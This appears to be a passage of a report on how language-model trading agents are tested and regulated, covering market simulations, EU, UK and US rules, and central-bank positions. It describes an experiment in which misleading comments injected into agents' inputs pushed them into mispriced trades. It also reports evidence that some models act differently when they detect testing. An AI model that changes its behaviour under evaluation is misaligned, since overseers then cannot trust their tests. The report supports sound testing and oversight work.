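In one robustness check, Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' buying, which is roughly what would happen if half of them lost a shared feed and stopped. Even without language-model agents, the slower selling program then lowered the price by 5.1% instead of 2.6%, and the crash modelled on 2010 reached 18.4% instead of 9.2%. The fast path and hard limits keep agents from adding to such a fall, but they can't replace the missing buyers. A fuller test would make half the buyers depend on one feed, cut that feed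 during a large sale, and measure how far the price falls before those buyers return.

### Other markets of language-model traders

Language-model traders can trade without making a market less stable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested them in a type of laboratory market where human traders tend to create bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the true value, whether all traders used the same model or different models competed. Their final results were more alike than those of human traders, so the stable prices aren't evidence that they made decisions independently.

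Ross and colleagues found both effects in one simulated market. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Every language-model agent saw a signal of that value, while the other participants traded at random. The more of these agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's input in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. When the true value was 120, an agent that corrected for the claimed error would calculate a value of about 92 to 96, so it would sell underpriced shares at 100. Every trade had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments only 54% of trades by Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so,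 and 42% of trades by agents using the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This test is harsh because the comments never contradicted one another and told the agents to trade on the lower value. Each setting had only three runs. But a faulty data supplier could create a similar situation by sending every customer the same wrong valuation. The agents' agreement would then be no evidence that the valuation was right, so a firm that uses several agents to check each other should give at least one of them a different data source.

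### The Bank of England's simulations

The Bank of England is working with international counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading. Its tests will focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off when markets are already under stress. CNA reported in April 2026 that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden had described the work in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

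The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents with tools, in ways that threaten the whole financial system, but warned that this could change quickly. By July the Bank was also looking at emergency stops for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

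A simulation of herding needs realistic buyers as well as realistic sellers. Central banks may be able to ask large trading firms which data feeds they have in common and what makes their systems pause, information that university researchers rarely get. Central banks could use the answers to simulate a feed failing and buyers then withdrawing.

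## What regulators require firms to test

EU rules require trading firms to test their algorithms before using them and to review them every year. US rules concentrate on the brokers that send orders to the exchange. Most of these rules are older than language-model agents. None of the rules lists the four faults (lost data feeds, venue outages, delay and false prices), but parts of each rule apply to them.

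### Algorithmic trading rules in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the details and took effect in January 2018. The UK kept the rules when it left the EU, and its markets regulator, the FCA, publishes them as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

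Before the example system can trade, its owner needs a clear method for developing and testing it. The tests must show that the system doesn't behave in unintended ways, that it still works in stressed markets, and that the owner can switch it off. The owner must run them in an environment separate from the live system. A conformance test then checks that the system communicates properly with the venue and processes market data correctly. For the launch, the owner has to set limits on orders, positions, and the number of instruments and venues.

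Once the system is live, the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at every venue immediately. It must also block orders outside set price and size limits, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must reconcile its record of orders and positions with those of its venues and brokers, in real time if they supply the data that fast. It must also have a continuity plan for the loss of systems, suppliers or data centres, and test it every year.

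*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* also requires the firm to review its systems, algorithms and strategies each year and write a validation report. Its internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The Dutch regulator AFM's self-assessment template covers the requirements article by article.

The yearly review includes a stress test. The firm doubles the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months and runs its systems at that load. It does the same with its highest trading volume. The regulation doesn't specify whether to count messages per second or per day, and the choice can determine whether a system passes. Suppose the busiest day brought 100 million messages. Doubled and spread evenly over 6.5 hours, that is about 8,500 a second, so a feed handler that can process 10,000 a second passes,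 even though it would fall behind in a real burst of 12,000 a second.

Even testing at twice the traffic of the busiest second may not be enough. Before the consolidated feed failed in August 2013, traffic from NYSE Arca reached more than 26 times its normal peak.

RTS 6 applies to investment firms and to some other businesses that are members of a trading venue. It doesn't cover private investors who trade through a broker, or most fund managers that aren't members of a venue. The testing requirements don't apply to an algorithm that only recommends trades, provided a person enters the orders by hand.

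### DORA and the technology behind the agent

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers the computer systems of most financial firms, including authorised crypto companies, and isn't specific to trading. Firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year. They choose the methods according to their risks, from a list that includes scenario, performance and end-to-end tests. Some firms, selected by supervisors, must also run a simulated cyberattack on their live systems, usually every three years.

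Continuity tests under DORA include switching from the main systems to the backups. A firm could use such a test to practise moving from one data centre's feeds to another's, but it could also satisfy the requirement without checking what the agent buys or sells during the switch.

If an agent supports a critical function and runs on an outside company's model, DORA requires the firm to have a plan for leaving that supplier. Very small firms have lighter testing duties, and DORA does not apply to private investors.

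### US rules for brokers and exchanges

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, applies to brokers with access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The broker must block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, fall outside price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer's agent can't switch them off. The broker must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

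The check for duplicates helps when an agent resends an order whose status it doesn't know, but the check may not recognise the second order as a duplicate if the agent has changed the price by a cent. The rule also doesn't require anyone to test the agent. When a private investor's agent trades US shares, the broker that sends the order to the exchange has to check it, but the investor doesn't have to find out what the agent does when its data fail.

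Regulation SCI, also from the SEC, covers exchanges, clearing agencies, the processors of the consolidated feeds and large alternative trading systems. It requires capacity stress tests and backup sites. It doesn't cover most trading firms, but each exchange must select some members to help test its backup site at least once a year. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

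FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, comes closer to covering the agent itself. Its 2015 guidance on algorithmic trading recommends testing algorithms before they go live and covers software development, risk assessment and the monitoring of trading systems. It describes good practice for members but creates no new rule.

The CFTC regulates the futures half of the example system. In 2015 it proposed testing standards for algorithmic traders, but in 2020 it withdrew them and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

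### How the rules apply to the four faults

| Fault | Explicitly required | Follows from a general duty | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data feed | Check that the system processes market data correctly; plan for the loss of a supplier (RTS 6) | Test the systems behind critical functions (DORA) | A frozen feed while the agent can still trade |
| Venue outage | Reconcile orders and positions; plan how to manage them in a disruption (RTS 6). Block apparent duplicates (Rule 15c3-5) | Prevent unintended behaviour (RTS 6) | An executed order whose confirmation never arrives |
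| Added delay | Test at twice the peak message load (RTS 6) | Keep working in stressed markets (RTS 6) | The longest safe delay, or a slow decision by a model |
| False prices | Block orders outside price limits (RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5) | Prevent unintended behaviour (RTS 6) | False news, or small price errors that pass every limit |

The general duties are broad enough that, after a large loss, a supervisor could reasonably argue that a firm that never tested its system with a dead feed had not done enough to prevent unintended behaviour. But a firm could carry out everything in the second column without seeing what its agent does when a confirmation goes missing.

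### Testing a model that can change

RTS 6 requires testing before a "substantial update", a term it does not define. A firm knows when it rewrites its agent's instructions, but if the supplier replaces the language model, the firm may find out only when the agent starts to trade differently. RTS 6 still holds the firm fully responsible for software it buys from others.

The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice before any change. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that model updates are among the terms now receiving more attention in AI contracts. The supplier may still retire the fixed version later, so the firm also needs time to test the replacement before the old model is withdrawn.

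The agent's answers also vary from run to run. RTS 6 sets no minimum number of runs and no acceptable failure rate, so a firm might record a single successful run as a pass. Suppose the agent buys on a stale price in 1% of runs, and an unannounced change to the model raises that to 5%. A nightly check of 59 runs has a 95% chance of at least one failure after the change, but it had a 45% chance before, so a single failure is weak evidence that the model has changed.

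With 200 runs and an alarm at six failures, the check detects the change about 94% of the time:

P(at least 6 failures in 200 runs) = 94% at a 5% failure rate, and 1.6% at a 1% failure rate

If the firm ran the check every night, it would then get a false alarm about once every two months. Nightly checks are practical for a fast price predictor, but an agent that needs four minutes per decision would take more than 13 hours to make 200 decisions one after another.

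Even in a separate test environment, with its own copy of the venue and the order gateway, the test agent may send requests to the same supplier's servers as the live agent. A test with thousands of requests could then slow the live agent or use up the firm's quota, unless the two agents have separate capacity.

The agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, mentions evidence that some models do this. Testers should therefore remove obvious clues, such as a tool named "simulator" or an account that always holds exactly $100,000.

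Firms had raised the general problem with the Bank months earlier. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants said generative and agentic systems were straining traditional validation methods.

### Supervisors' findings in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at proprietary trading firms. It found improvements since its previous review in 2018, but also weaknesses in some firms' yearly self-assessments. Firms should record in these self-assessments which faults they have tested, so gaps make the testing hard to judge afterwards.

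The FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice with AI in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that operational resilience was one of the three main themes, and that the FCA said firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. For a trading firm, a near miss might be an agent that tried to buy the same shares 50 times before a hard limit stopped it. Supervisors could learn from such reports which faults are common, information that no public source currently provides.

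A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA suggests that few UK firms need such tests for language-model agents yet. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or make similar high-impact decisions. According to Legal 500, these detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't represent the whole sector.

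The same survey found a more common weakness in firms' reliance on outside suppliers, which provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with model suppliers. Many firms described their cloud supplier as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

In the US, FINRA's oversight report of December 2025 warned members about AI agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority, and about decisions that are hard to trace. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US bank regulators have since asked banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, and how they can shut the agents down. These questions centre on uses such as cybersecurity,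 and bank regulators don't oversee most trading firms.

Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr spoke more directly about trading in November 2026. He warned of herding and market manipulation, and said developers struggle to make models well controlled, explainable and replicable, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

### The Bank of England's position

RTS 6 already requires each firm to have its own kill switch. In her June speech, Breeden said the central banks' simulations could explore several safeguards, including a switch for the whole market that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Another was to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

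In the speech, Breeden didn't propose a rule or specify who would operate the switch, what would trigger it, or whether it would stop all trading or only trading by AI agents. Stopping only the agents would require a reliable way to recognise their orders, while stopping all trading would also block people trying to hedge, as the CME outage did.

Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a change of position after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. The text of the speech supports this reading, though Breeden was cautious. She said the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. She also thought it unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes.

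In October, Bloomberg reported that the Bank of England might run a stress test on AI. The article, which Claims Journal published as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), relies on unnamed sources. One said AI was an option for the next system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise that examines how banks, funds and other firms affect one another in a crisis. A second said the Bank had made no decision, and a third said other topics were possible. The current exercise, on private markets, is due to end in 2027.

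According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank has confirmed that a different test, its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience, will include a scenario with advanced AI. The test will examine how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. The disruption could include the loss of systems a trading agent depends on, but the announced subject is cyber incidents. Only the system-wide exercise would be suited to finding out whether many firms' agents would sell at the same time.

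The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed AI agents again on 19 November. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes their use in systemically important functions as apparently still limited. The committee wants firms to test and monitor whether agents stay within their objectives and constraints "rather than assuming such alignment". It also concluded that firms' controls will need to evolve and that the authorities will need to assess whether system-wide safeguards are adequate.

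The record doesn't mention a market-wide kill switch, so the idea was still a subject for research nearly five months after Breeden's speech. For agents that act for consumers, the committee did call for traceability, which means being able to identify which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. A kill switch aimed only at AI agents would need much the same information about every order.

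The UK can designate suppliers as critical third parties, which gives regulators direct powers over the services those companies provide to the financial sector. The Treasury designated five more on 17 November. The committee expects this regime to only partly address some risks from advanced AI. From March 2027, firms will have to report their important suppliers in a common format. Regulators could use those reports to choose tests of faults that would affect many trading firms at once.

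### Technology-neutral or AI-specific rules

The FCA is the clearest supporter of relying on existing rules. Legal 500 reports that its head, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of its current powers. FINRA took a similar position in 2024, when it reminded members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. CFTC staff sent a similar reminder to the firms they oversee in December 2024.

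The case for technology-neutral rules is that a bad order does the same damage whoever or whatever chose it. A special rule for AI agents would not have covered Knight Capital's order router, which followed fixed rules, and might encourage firms to describe their AI agents as something else. It would also be hard to apply to systems that combine a language model with fixed rules.

Among UK regulators, Breeden has made the strongest case for asking whether neutral rules are still enough. Existing rules often assume that a firm can test a finished version of its software and that a person can step in. Those assumptions are weaker when a supplier updates the software without notice or an agent trades overnight. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for "more extensive model testing" before and after release, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. That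 would make AI developers, who are not covered by trading rules, responsible for part of the testing. Even the EU's AI Act does not list trading algorithms as a high-risk use.

More precise neutral rules could settle much of the disagreement. A requirement to test every trading system with a frozen feed, a slow venue, and executed orders whose confirmations never arrive would apply equally to Knight's router and to a language-model agent. AI-specific rules would then be needed mainly for what is new, such as retesting after a supplier's update and running enough tests to account for varying answers.

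More precise tests also take more work, and a small firm may need weeks to build a venue simulator that withholds confirmations. Regulators could reduce this work by asking venues to simulate these faults in their own test systems, which every member could use. But neither approach tests for herding among different firms' agents, because each firm can test only its own.
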